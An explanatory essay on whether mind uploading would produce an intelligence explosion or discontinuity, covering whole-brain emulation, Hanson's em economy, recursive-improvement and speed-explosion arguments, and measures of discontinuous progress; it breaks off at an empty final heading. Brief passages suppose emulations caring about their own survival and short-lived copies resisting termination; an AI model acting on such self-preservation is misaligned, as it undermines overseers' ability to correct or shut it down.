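# Whether mind uploading would produce an intelligence explosion or a discontinuous change

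## What an uploaded mind is and why it might change the world quickly

Mind uploading is a proposed way of putting a human mind onto a computer. Engineers would scan a person's brain in fine detail, build a software model of it and run the model. If the model is detailed enough to behave as that particular brain would, it is a whole-brain emulation (an emulation, for short), and an emulation of a particular person is an upload. Nobody has made one. In September 2026, responding to excitement over simulated insects, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies" either.

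If mind uploading works, the world might change quickly. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* that if one emulation, or "em", were trained to do a job and copied a million times, the world economy might double every few weeks. Other writers expect uploads to design better minds, which would design better ones still. But the first upload might also be a very expensive machine that thinks no better than its donor did, and perhaps more slowly. Judging among these possibilities requires some knowledge of what an upload would be and how little its makers would have to understand to build one.

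### From a brain to a running program

The working definition comes from a May 2007 workshop held by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned its discussions into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, which lists the assumptions that could make the idea unworkable if they are false.

They define a simulation as reproducing a system's outward behaviour, and an emulation as also reproducing the internal causes of that behaviour. The original system has a state x that changes under inputs I by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and it has an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state X and rule F, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives nearly the same outputs. It emulates the first if, in addition, F is the same rule as f apart from a one-to-one relabelling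 of the states.

That standard is too high for a brain if taken strictly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences at the start grow until two runs diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker test, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's normal noise. An upload that passed might act differently from the original on a given occasion, but only in ways the original could have acted.

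*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction and illustrates why it matters. A language model trained on someone's diary may write just like the diarist, but the diary holds far less information than the diarist's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

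Technicians would have to go into the brain tissue to get that information, and the most readily available methods destroy the brain. Technicians fix it chemically, cut it into extremely thin sections and image them, usually with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are around 50 nanometres across or less, so participants at the Oxford workshop converged on a scanning resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

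To turn the images into a model, software corrects distortions, fills in lost data, traces each neuron from one section to the next and finds the synapses, the junctions where one cell signals to another. The resulting map of neurons and connections, called a connectome, is not enough to run a simulation. As Mineault explains, it gives the number of synapses between two cells but leaves out the strength of each synapse, the time a signal takes to cross it and the electrical properties of each neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom listed whether researchers could deduce such things from the scan alone as an open question. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still call the problem unsolved. They add an initial stage in which researchers record the brain's activity while its owner is alive, both to set the missing values and to check the finished model.

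Each unit in the model also needs a rule for how its state changes as signals arrive. Researchers disagree about what should count as a unit. The Sandberg and Bostrom roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules to quantum interactions, and participants in an informal poll at the workshop favoured levels four to six. Level four represents networks of neurons that fire in spikes, level five the electrical state of cell membranes, and level six the concentrations of chemicals inside each compartment of a cell.

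Stopping at any of these levels works only if brains have what physicists call scale separation, meaning that one can reproduce behaviour at that level without simulating the details below it. A programmer can copy the behaviour of a computer chip by tracking its bits and ignoring the currents underneath, because the currents affect the bits only in regular ways. This doesn't work for turbulent water, where the small eddies affect the large ones. If brains resemble turbulent water at every practical scale, whole-brain emulation is infeasible, as Sandberg and Bostrom accept.

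The last step is to run the model. The emulated brain needs a body to be of much use, and this can be a robot or a second piece of software that turns motor signals into movements and sends sensations back. A software body also needs simulated surroundings. The body and surroundings matter because people deprived of sensation or movement show intellectual and perceptual deficits within days. The spinal cord also seems to do some learning itself, so an upload made from the head alone and attached to a generic cord might spend months of its own time more or less paralysed while the two adapted to each other.

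Sandberg and Bostrom define increasingly demanding levels of success for brain emulation. The lowest are an inventory of the brain's parts and a complete scan. Next is a model that shows brain-like activity, such as the slow waves of sleep, then one with the full range of human behaviour and learning, then one recognisable as a particular individual with most of that person's memories and skills. Higher still is an emulation that can perform all the tasks of some normally human job. This level matters most for the pace of change, because an emulation that could only reproduce sleep would be a major achievement in neuroscience but would have no direct effect on the supply of labour.

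### Porting a program that nobody understands

Hanson described much the same procedure in the magazine Extropy in 1994, fourteen years before the roadmap, and compared it to porting software. When a company wants an old program on a new machine, its engineers can study what the program does and write a new one that does the same. Or they can port it, which means carrying the existing program over piece by piece. To port it, they must understand the language it is written in, but they don't need to understand the program itself.

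In this analogy, the brain's language is the behaviour of small units such as synapses and cells, and its program is whatever arrangement of those units makes up a person. Creating intelligence from scratch is like writing a new program, while uploading is like porting an existing one. In a later interview, Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson described the idea in terms of an emulator, which is software that makes a new computer look like the old one so that the old program runs on it unchanged.

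The comparison also gave him a reason to think that uploads might come before human-level AI. The brain is among the most complex systems known, and designing a mind may be among the hardest tasks people ever attempt. Computers as powerful as a brain could therefore arrive long before anyone knew how to program them to human standard, while the biology of single cells, a simpler subject, could be understood sooner. His scenario depends on uploads coming first, because they are valuable workers only if human labour is still scarce when they appear. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that if human-level AI came first, some of the scientific and economic reasons for emulating brains would vanish, although such an AI might also greatly speed up neuroscience.

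Porting a mind requires less than a full understanding of the brain, but more than the word "porting" suggests. Researchers need theories about which features of the tissue matter, and they need to understand enough about higher brain function to judge whether a test model is behaving properly. In 2008 they knew of about ten major neurotransmitters and more than two hundred other substances that adjust how neurons respond, and the count was still rising. If a model omits an important one, the port fails in ways that are hard to diagnose. In his Extropy article, Hanson expects models that are almost good enough, but wrong on some detail such as the hormonal regulation of emotion, to go mad or attempt suicide.

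If a port succeeds, the new mind starts with the original person's knowledge, temper and ambitions. The upload of a contract lawyer knows contract law and is no better at chemistry than the lawyer was. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, expects emulations to share the basic values of the people they came from, but to differ in some lesser values because their circumstances differ. For example, an emulation that wants to survive will probably care more about the fate of emulations than an ordinary person does. Designers might also tamper with an emulation's values. Still, its faults would be familiar human ones.

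The people who make an uploaded mind might not be able to explain how it thinks. They could copy it on the first day, but it might take them years to learn how to make it more intelligent.

Designed AI is AI that people build or train without copying any individual brain. Its strengths can differ from the human pattern and its goals depend on how its makers built or trained it, whereas an upload starts with a person's abilities and motives.

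### What changes once a mind is software

Arguments for rapid change lean on a handful of things that one can do with software and cannot do with a living brain.

An uploaded mind would run faster on a faster computer, so it could do more thinking in a day. In Extropy, Hanson calculated that a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall could carry a mind running at roughly 260 times human speed on about 16 watts. He assumed that a brain model needs 10^15 instructions per second to run at human speed and that engineers can build computers out of molecular-scale mechanical parts. But Sandberg and Bostrom think early emulations would probably run slower than biological brains if computing power were the bottleneck. Distance between machines could also slow an emulation. A nerve signal takes at least about a millisecond to cross the brain, and light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so an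 emulation running at human speed on machines further apart than that would have delays that no brain has. At a thousand times human speed, the limit would be 300 metres.

Hanson thought copying was the most dramatic property of uploads. If engineers can read out an upload's state and write it into a second machine, there are two minds, identical at that moment but different afterward as their experiences diverge. The second needs no childhood or schooling. A stored copy can also serve as a backup. If an accident destroys the running upload, its owners or friends can start the last saved version, which lacks only what happened since it was saved. An upload could also be sent over an ordinary communication line.

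Finally, the model can be edited. Anyone with access can change it, run it, and return to the saved state if the result is bad, which surgeons and teachers have never been able to do. It is less clear how useful such edits would be while nobody understands how the mind works. Hanson imagines that early changes would be crude, comparable to the effects of drugs. He places substantial redesign, such as merging two copies into one, in a later period when people know far more about how the brain is organised.

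All this requires three technologies: scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, models of every kind of brain cell, and cheap computers. Hanson said in the Scientific American interview that none was good enough yet, but that all three probably would be within roughly a century. Computers improve because a huge market pays for them, while microscopy and neuron models depend mostly on research budgets. There is hardly any demand outside emulation for a few of the necessary skills, such as handling great numbers of tissue blocks without losing any. Sandberg and Bostrom judged progress in these skills the hardest to forecast.

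### Consciousness and identity

Philosophers disagree about whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original, and Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, discusses both questions. Biological theorists hold that only living tissue can be conscious. Chalmers sides with the functionalists, who hold that the right causal organisation is enough in any material. He is unsure about identity. If a harmless scan produced a digital copy of Dave and left his brain intact, most people would say that the biological original was Dave. It is then hard to see why destroying the brain would make the copy Dave. Most arguments about the pace of change don't depend on settling these questions, because an upload affects an employer or a laboratory through what it does. For his argument about superintelligence, Chalmers therefore defines intelligence by behaviour alone,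 since systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they felt anything. However, doubts about consciousness and identity could limit the supply of volunteers. Chalmers writes that he would hesitate before a procedure that destroyed his brain, and many people would surely refuse. Hanson argues in Extropy that uploads would displace other workers even if very few people volunteered, though more slowly, because each volunteer who agreed to be copied could fill a great many jobs.

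## What would count as an explosion or a discontinuity

People usually use "explosion" to mean a process in which the results of one round make the next round faster or bigger. Copying a few volunteers into a great many jobs would upset the labour market, but it could happen once and stop, in which case it wouldn't be an explosion in this sense. What grows might be intelligence, speed, the number of researchers or economic output, and an argument that works for one can fail for another. A discontinuity is a jump in some measurement. It doesn't require feedback, which can itself run for years without causing a jump.

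### Smarter minds that design smarter minds

The statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

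Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. He uses "AI" for any artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human, so a working emulation of an ordinary person would qualify. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far above that human as that human is above a mouse. Good's argument covers only the step from AI+ to AI++. Getting from AI to AI+ is a real difficulty for uploads, because copying a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent.

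Reaching AI++ depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which holds that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, a machine more intelligent than its makers can build one that exceeds it by a similar margin, and enough of these steps lead to superintelligence. But Chalmers also considers how the thesis might fail. A 10 percent gain in intelligence might lead to only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Those gains would compound to about 21 percent in total, however many generations followed, so each machine could design a better one forever without producing an explosion.

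Whether growth counts as an explosion also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) shows in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that a change of scale can also create an explosion. Suppose a perfect chess program has intelligence 1, and the best program at time t has intelligence t. Intelligence then rises steadily to 1. But if we convert each intelligence score I to 1/(1 − I), the same programs reach infinite intelligence at t = 1.

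Whether real chess programs have undergone an explosion also depends on what you measure. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, plots their ratings on the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64 percent. The ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially.

Chalmers avoids this problem by replacing general intelligence with an ability that helps to create more of itself. Programming is a candidate, since better programmers might write programs that are even better at programming. Other abilities would explode only if they increased along with that one, which he finds more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. This version is easier to test because programming ability is measurable.

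Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use the term more loosely, to mean a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity. Rapid progress by human engineers would fit that definition but not Good's, in which the machines do the designing.

### Faster minds that design faster computers

A speed explosion doesn't require anyone to become more intelligent. Chalmers quotes a short version of the argument from a 1996 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by chip designers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the newest chips. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, then six months, then three:

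2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

After n doublings, 4(1 − 1/2^n) years have passed and the designers think 2^n times as fast as at the start. Their speed therefore passes every finite value before the end of the fourth year. If they received faster chips continuously rather than in steps, they would reach the limit sooner, after 2/ln 2 (about 2.9) years.

Speed and intelligence can each explode without the other. The same engineer could run on faster and faster machines without having better ideas, or more and more intelligent engineers could work at a constant speed. For this reason, Chalmers stipulates that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence. But the two explosions would work well together. If the first generation took two years, and each new one were twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent without limit, there would be infinitely many generations within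 four years.

The infinity shouldn't be taken literally. Hanson replied to an early version of the argument in a short November 1996 mailing-list message, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*. He pointed out that computer power isn't the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky hadn't shown why it should double every two subjective years. By 1998 Yudkowsky was calling the series an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument. In another message, *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, he admitted he had no justification for assuming that the doublings go on forever or that AIs would have exactly human abilities.

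The four-year limit depends on the doublings never ending. If physics sets a maximum speed, the series stops after a finite number of steps and the designers carry on at that speed. Chalmers accepts that such limits exist, but thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near them.

A temporary stall in progress matters less if the researchers are fast uploads, because it takes up less calendar time. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines that chip engineers are uploads and that progress stops for ten years of their time. If they already think 64 times as fast as we do, the stall lasts about eight weeks for everyone else.

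The limit also depends on the whole design cycle speeding up along with the designers, and this is where fixed waiting times come in. Suppose each new generation of chips needs some calendar time that faster thinking can't shorten, perhaps because a chemical process takes as long as it takes. Adding even a small constant to every term means that the series no longer has a finite sum. Here are the calendar years needed to reach various speeds, with different waits added to each doubling:

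| Speed compared with the start | No fixed wait | Three months per doubling | One year per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.0 | 2.25 | 3.0 |
| 8 times | 3.5 | 4.25 | 6.5 |
| 32 times | 3.9 | 5.1 | 8.9 |
| 1,024 times | 4.0 | 6.5 | 14.0 |
| About a million times | 4.0 | 9.0 | 24.0 |

With a fixed wait, growth settles to roughly one doubling per waiting period. That is ordinary exponential growth, though with a three-month wait, speed could still rise sixteenfold every year. Yudkowsky avoids the problem by supposing that the uploads also get faster sensors and robotic hands. He says that if these were the bottleneck, the calculation should use their rate of improvement instead of the rate for chips.

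Improvements take longer in some parts of the industry than in others, and Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* uses this difference to divide Good's intelligence explosion into three types. In a software explosion, AI improving software is enough to accelerate progress. An AI-technology explosion also needs AI to improve chip technology, and a full-stack explosion needs it to improve chip production as well. Software feedback has the shortest delays because training a new model takes much less time than building a chip factory. Hutter, however, considers an intelligence explosion implausible on a fixed amount of computing power, even with better algorithms.

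Yudkowsky doesn't think the speed explosion has begun, even though engineers already use computers to design computers. He guesses that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future would shorten the doubling time for chips from eighteen months to about seventeen, and that making them use ten-year-old computers would lengthen it to about nineteen. If the engineers were uploads running on the chips, however, chips six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast. A commenter objected that engineers can't design modern chips without powerful computers to simulate them. Yudkowsky, who noted that he didn't work at Intel, thought older machines would mostly be adequate, but allowed that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem.

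### More researchers and a faster economy

Chalmers traces the speed explosion to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, but Solomonoff's equations mainly describe the size of a research community. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) starts with a machine that can solve problems about as well as a human in a few fields, including computer science. Solomonoff thought it wouldn't take much more than ten years after that to build ten thousand duplicates, which together would roughly match the world's computer scientists.

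Let c be the size of the research community, with the human one counting as 1, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, scaled so that R = 1 buys one extra community a year at the starting price. Then

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Solomonoff sets A at 0.1733, so that a community of constant size 1 would halve the cost of computing every four years. In the first equation, money buys researchers. In the second, researchers make computing cheaper, so the same money then buys more researchers. For any positive budget R, c becomes infinite in a finite time: 4.62 years if R is 1, 11.11 if it is 0.1, and 21.51 if it is 0.01. Cutting the budget to a hundredth therefore makes c take less than five times as long to become infinite.

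Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper, which it had done only because engineers kept introducing radically new technologies. He still thought the research community could grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years. Chalmers calls this rapid growth in the number of artificial researchers a population explosion.

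Adding more minds differs from making one mind bigger. Solomonoff noted in an afterthought that two scientists working more or less independently get about twice as much done as one, while the parts of one large machine could share everything in full detail and might do far better. Hutter considers a society of uploads that spends all its extra computing power on adding members, each as limited as before. The society may produce more inventions per year, and perhaps it becomes more intelligent as a whole, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But he sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

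A new growth mode begins when world economic output starts doubling at a new, roughly steady rate, whatever the cause. This happened after the arrival of farming and then of industry, and it would happen again in Hanson's scenario of copied workers. Growth in such a mode is exponential, so output never becomes infinite in a finite time. An economy that doubled every month would grow far faster than any in history, but after a year it would be 4,096 times as large.

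### Three schools of singularity

People often call all of these things "the singularity". Yudkowsky complained about this in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and distinguished three schools of thought.

The accelerating change school, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that advances in technology speed up further advances. In its strong form, the school also claims that progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when something like human-level AI will arrive. It sees the singularity as a stage on such a curve. An upload that appeared decades earlier than predicted would be evidence against the strong claim.

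The event horizon school comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who coined the term "singularity" in this sense. Its criterion is the arrival of minds smarter than ours, because we would have to be at least that smart to predict what they would do. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge describes writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate. A great many uploads of ordinary people wouldn't clearly count as this kind of singularity, since they would still think like people.

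For the intelligence explosion school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky, the singularity is the feedback that Good described. Yudkowsky compares this feedback to a nuclear chain reaction because each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average were 0.9, one improvement would produce ten in total, counting itself, before the process died out. If the average is above 1, the process continues until it hits physical limits.

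The schools' strong claims conflict, although their modest claims support one another. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that such AI wouldn't speed up chip research, which contradicts the intelligence explosion school. They also predict what the event horizon school says nobody can predict.

### Measuring a jump

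*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, measures how sudden an advance was by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, arrived at once. The group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The extra 200 units represent 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large.

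The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, produced a discontinuity of 2,085 years in the speed of sending a short message across the ocean. Nuclear weapons produced one of about 7,000 years in the energy released per unit weight of explosive. But they don't clearly seem to have made explosives more cost-effective, although AI Impacts calls the evidence for this weak. Whether an invention counts as a discontinuity can therefore depend on which measure is used.

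Whether a change counts as a discontinuity also depends on the curve you fit to the earlier data. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend if you fit an exponential curve to ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if you fit a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate itself keeps rising. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* notes that world output over the past 10,000 years fits a hyperbolic pattern. Even a spectacular acceleration in economic growth might therefore be continuous with what came before.

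AI Impacts found ten events that produced large discontinuities and clearly broke with the earlier trend. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so their sample doesn't fairly represent technology in general.

A jump in level is also different from a change in growth rate. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft set a speed record 19 years ahead of the trend, a fairly modest jump. From then on the record rose by an average of 129 miles per hour each year, compared with 16 before. The faster growth mattered more than the jump, but nobody could have seen it from the 1956 record alone. AI Impacts generally waits until the third data point before it recognises a faster trend.

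A jump in a technology does not always produce a jump in its effects. Penicillin was a remarkable drug, but AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in American deaths from syphilis. The first human emulation could likewise be a jump in technology without producing a jump in its effects.

By this method, whether the speed explosion counts as a moderate discontinuity depends on how often speed is measured. If computing speed used to double every two years, each new doubling represents two years of earlier progress, so no single doubling can arrive more than two years early. Somebody who recorded every doubling would see speed grow without limit but never find a moderate discontinuity. If they instead measured only at the end of year three and just before the end of year four, they would see speed rise from 4 times its starting value to 1,024 times. That is eight doublings,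 or sixteen years of earlier progress in one year, which is a discontinuity of fifteen years.

### Sudden for whom?

How often someone can check for changes depends partly on how fast they think. Hutter imagines a society of software minds, called insiders, watched by ordinary humans outside. If extra computing power speeds up the insiders and their virtual surroundings equally, the insiders notice no change in their own world. If they can observe ours, they see it slow down.

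The outsiders, by contrast, see the insiders speed up. For a while they can record what the insiders do and play it back in slow motion, though they fall further and further behind. Eventually their recording equipment can't keep up, and Hutter doubts that they could still connect what they saw with intelligence, since it might look like noise. So the insiders may not experience an explosion because everything around them speeds up too, and the outsiders may not recognise one because they can't follow it. Hutter asks in what sense an intelligence explosion has then happened.

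This is a good reason not to define an explosion by how it feels, but outsiders would still have something to measure. In Hutter's scenario, physical factories build better computers from the insiders' blueprints, and outsiders could count the factories even if they couldn't follow the reasoning behind them. He also distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, from an outward one, in which computers take over more and more matter. Outsiders could treat an inward explosion as a curiosity, but they would certainly notice an outward one, because they would be competing with the computers for resources.

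Physical factories are also a problem for the uploads, because their virtual surroundings can speed up with them but a factory may not. The more the uploads depend on the outside world, the more they notice how slow it has become relative to them.

### Three test cases

A single upload running at human speed would not be an intelligence explosion. It would add one mind to a world that has billions, and it couldn't design chips any faster than the donor could. In Chalmers's terms, it would be AI if the donor was of at least average intelligence, but it wouldn't be AI+ even if the donor was the most intelligent person alive. It might still be a discontinuity in some technical measure, such as the number of neurons in the largest working emulation, depending on what came before it. AI Impacts doesn't calculate a discontinuity with fewer than two earlier data points, so there would be no figure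 to report if nobody had emulated a smaller brain first.

A million uploads running at human speed, all copies of one chip designer, would be a hundred times the ten thousand machines that Solomonoff imagined. By his equations, the cost of computing would then halve about every two weeks. But he assumes that a hundred times as many researchers make progress a hundred times as fast. Yudkowsky disagrees. He thinks ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years.

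Making the million copies is a one-time jump in level and may not lead to further growth. Yudkowsky compares weak feedback to a man who buys one bond and spends the interest every year. His income rises once and stays there, whereas an investor who keeps reinvesting gets exponential growth. The copies become a population explosion only if their work pays for more copies, whose work pays for still more. What they work on also matters, since a million copies of a contract lawyer would make contracts very cheap but do little to lower the price of computers. If the whole economy settled into a faster doubling time, that would be a new growth mode, even though none of the copies would be smarter than the original.

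Finally, an upload running at a thousand times human speed would get through ten years of thought in less than four days. Chalmers stipulates that a gain in speed alone doesn't make it AI+. From outside, though, greater speed may be hard to distinguish from greater intelligence. Hutter points out that an agent which thinks faster than its surroundings makes more intelligent decisions per unit of outside time. A client who receives two working years of analysis in an afternoon may not care which to call it. Counting years of earlier progress doesn't help here either, because the speed of an individual human mind has barely changed in recorded history, so there is no earlier rate to divide by.

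A speed explosion would require an upload to design faster hardware, move onto it and repeat the process. If a factory takes three months to make each new chip, an upload running at 1,000 times human speed would wait 250 years of its own time for the next upgrade.

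## What speed and copying would do without any gain in intelligence

Plenty of work doesn't involve waiting for a factory. At a thousand times human speed, an uploaded mathematician could do a subjective year's work in about 8.8 hours. Hanson suggested in Extropy that uploads could earn a living as mathematicians or novelists even with very crude hands and eyes.

### How much waiting costs a fast mind

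Most research needs more than thought. Suppose researchers on a five-year project spend four years thinking and one waiting on physical experiments. Uploads that think a thousand times as fast would finish the thinking in 35 hours, but the experiments would still take a year, so the project would go only about five times faster.

In general, if waiting takes up a share w of the original time and thinking becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes

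1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

times as fast. However large s gets, this can't exceed 1/w, which is five when w is 20 percent.

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 1,000 times as fast | No limit on thinking speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Most of the time saved comes from the first increases in speed. Uploads running at ten times human speed would finish the five-year project in 1.4 years, and a further hundredfold speedup would save less than five more months.

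These figures assume that the uploads run the same experiments in the same order, but they would probably change the plan. With a thousand subjective years to think during each year of waiting, they could design experiments that answer more questions at once, and copies of them could run many experiments in parallel. That doesn't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

Uploads might also speed up physical work by using smaller bodies. In 1994 Hanson designed one 7 millimetres tall, roughly 1/260 the height of a person. If its arm moved through the air at the same speed as a human arm, it would complete a movement in 1/260 of the time, fast enough for a mind running at 260 times human speed. Such a body might handle small objects very quickly, but it wouldn't make crops grow faster. Hanson thought these uploads would produce so much heat that they would glow like Tinkerbell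 in air, or might live underwater to keep cool. He pictured billions of them in one high-rise building, given enough power and cooling. At 16 watts each, a billion would need 16 gigawatts, about the output of sixteen large nuclear reactors.

Hanson didn't expect the first uploads to run at such speeds. Most of their co-workers would still be ordinary people, and machines and procedures would be suited to human reflexes, so faster hardware might not be worth its price. It would be worth buying later, when whole communities of uploads could agree on a faster standard. He later told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that he expected a typical upload to run at a thousand times human speed.

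At 5 percent interest, money doubles in about 14 years, which an upload running a thousand times as fast as a human would experience as 14,000 years. Few people would wait that long, so fast uploads would have little reason to invest unless interest rates rose along with their speed. Hanson thought rates would rise if fast uploads could also accumulate wealth faster, but their ability to do so depends on whether the physical economy keeps up with them.

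### One willing lawyer

Copying requires less of the physical world than speed does, since a copy running at human speed can take over an existing job. Hanson's argument starts with one upload, a contract lawyer who doesn't much care whether there are more of her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy, which would start from scratch while the original kept her job, spouse and possessions. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether it could earn enough as a contract lawyer to reach some minimum standard.

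If contract lawyers earn far more than that minimum, nobody has to give the copy any money. A lender can pay for its hardware, and the copy can work off the debt and still prefer existing to not existing. The same reasoning applies to each new copy, so lenders and lawyers keep adding copies until wages have dropped so far that another copy wouldn't find life worthwhile.

Suppose a million contract lawyers earn $90,000 a year each, and that $15,000 a year covers a copy's hardware, its loan repayments and the least it would accept for itself. Copying continues until the wage falls to $15,000. If clients keep spending the same total, they get six times as much legal work, done by six million lawyers. If they want only twice as much work, there are two million lawyers, and clients save $60 billion a year. The wage is the same in both cases because it is set by the cost of one more copy. Human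 lawyers who can't live on $15,000 have to find other work.

Wages can therefore fall while total wealth rises. Hanson expected most people to come out ahead if they owned a fair share of the capital, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads. Someone whose only asset is the ability to work would lose badly. He suggested taxing uploads to compensate the losers, but admitted that governments often fail to make such deals.

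An upload population could grow as fast as factories could build hardware, lenders could finance it and employers could absorb new workers. Hanson thought people's reluctance to live in poverty would not stop this growth, because uploads who would accept very low wages would have the most copies, and lenders would look for such people from the start. Growth would stop only when a further cut in living standards made copies too unproductive to cover their costs.

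### Four premises

The argument holds only if copies are cheap, some people agree to be copied, the copies can do the work, and nobody stops them.

Duplicating the file would cost very little, but each copy also needs a machine to run on. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson guessed that the first machine might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions and the millionth copy thousands or less. A million-dollar machine that lasts five years must earn $200,000 a year before electricity and interest, so it would replace only very highly paid workers, whereas a $10,000 machine with the same lifespan must earn only $2,000 a year. If hardware prices halve every two years, that drop in price takes about thirteen years, and uploads would replace progressively lower-paid workers over that time. Wages would collapse suddenly only if hardware were already cheap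 when the first upload worked.

Consent needn't be a serious obstacle if a few volunteers can fill a great many jobs, but low wages also require competition. A single family of copies with no rivals could limit its own numbers and charge far more than a copy costs, much as software companies do. Hanson allowed for this by specifying that there must be enough willing uploads that they can't conspire to keep wages up. Copies must also remain willing to work after they are made. In *The Age of Em*, most ems are "spurs", copies that work for a few hours and then end or retire. Hanson doesn't expect them to resist, but the reviewer in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* thought this could be a huge source of conflict, because every spur would be a full emulation of a human mind.

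Whether copies could do the work depends on the job. Hanson thought janitors would be safe from replacement for longer than programmers, since early uploads would lack good bodies. The economist Kling (2008) doubts that a brain emulator is possible at all, because the brain depends on the body's experience. He doesn't see how an emulator could direct his body to catch a baseball without having lived in that body while he learned. One commenter replied that the original brain did live in that body, and that the emulator would copy what it had learned. Another said he would be impressed by an artificial brain that needed a year or two of practice. Kling's objection is more serious for a carpenter than for a contract lawyer. But even lawyers learn much of their job from colleagues, and a million copies of one lawyer would tend to miss the same things. Hanson conceded that this sameness would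 be a disadvantage in creative trades.

Hanson argued in 1994 that a ban on uploads would only delay the change unless it covered the whole world, because some country would go ahead. Delay would also make the change more sudden, since computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime. He thought people might run uploads in secret. By his figures, that is plausible for a thousand tiny uploads, which would together draw 16 kilowatts, but not for a billion. Governments may be unable to prevent every copy, but they could still prevent a population large enough to transform the economy.

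### Why growth might speed up

Hanson's 2008 article is an attempt to explain why copying would make the economy keep growing faster, rather than raise output only once.

Hanson notes that machines have been replacing workers for centuries without any such acceleration. Machines compete with people for some tasks, but doing those tasks well makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Mass-produced cars ruined saddle makers but raised the pay of machinists and car designers. Hanson pictures tasks as a landscape, with those best done by people on high ground and those best done by machines under a rising sea. So far the sea has risen along a slope, covering a few tasks at a time. Emulations would be about as good as people at most things, so most tasks would sit at nearly the same height, and a small fall in the price of emulations would flood most of them at once.

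Hanson sees three reasons why growth would be faster once most workers are computers. Making a worker would take far less time than raising and educating a child, which he thinks could double or quadruple growth rates. The cost of computing falls faster than the economy grows, so the cost of a worker would fall faster too. And a larger, faster-growing computer industry would improve computers more quickly.

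The article gives a number only for the first of these, and quadrupling today's growth rate would cut the economy's doubling time from 15 years to just under four. The other two reasons would have to account for the rest of the speedup. A reader's comment on *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a result from Hanson's formal model of machine intelligence in which output grows 45 percent a year instead of 4.3 percent, doubling every 18 months. Such growth would be astonishing, but it is still far slower than doubling every month.

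### Learning from two transitions

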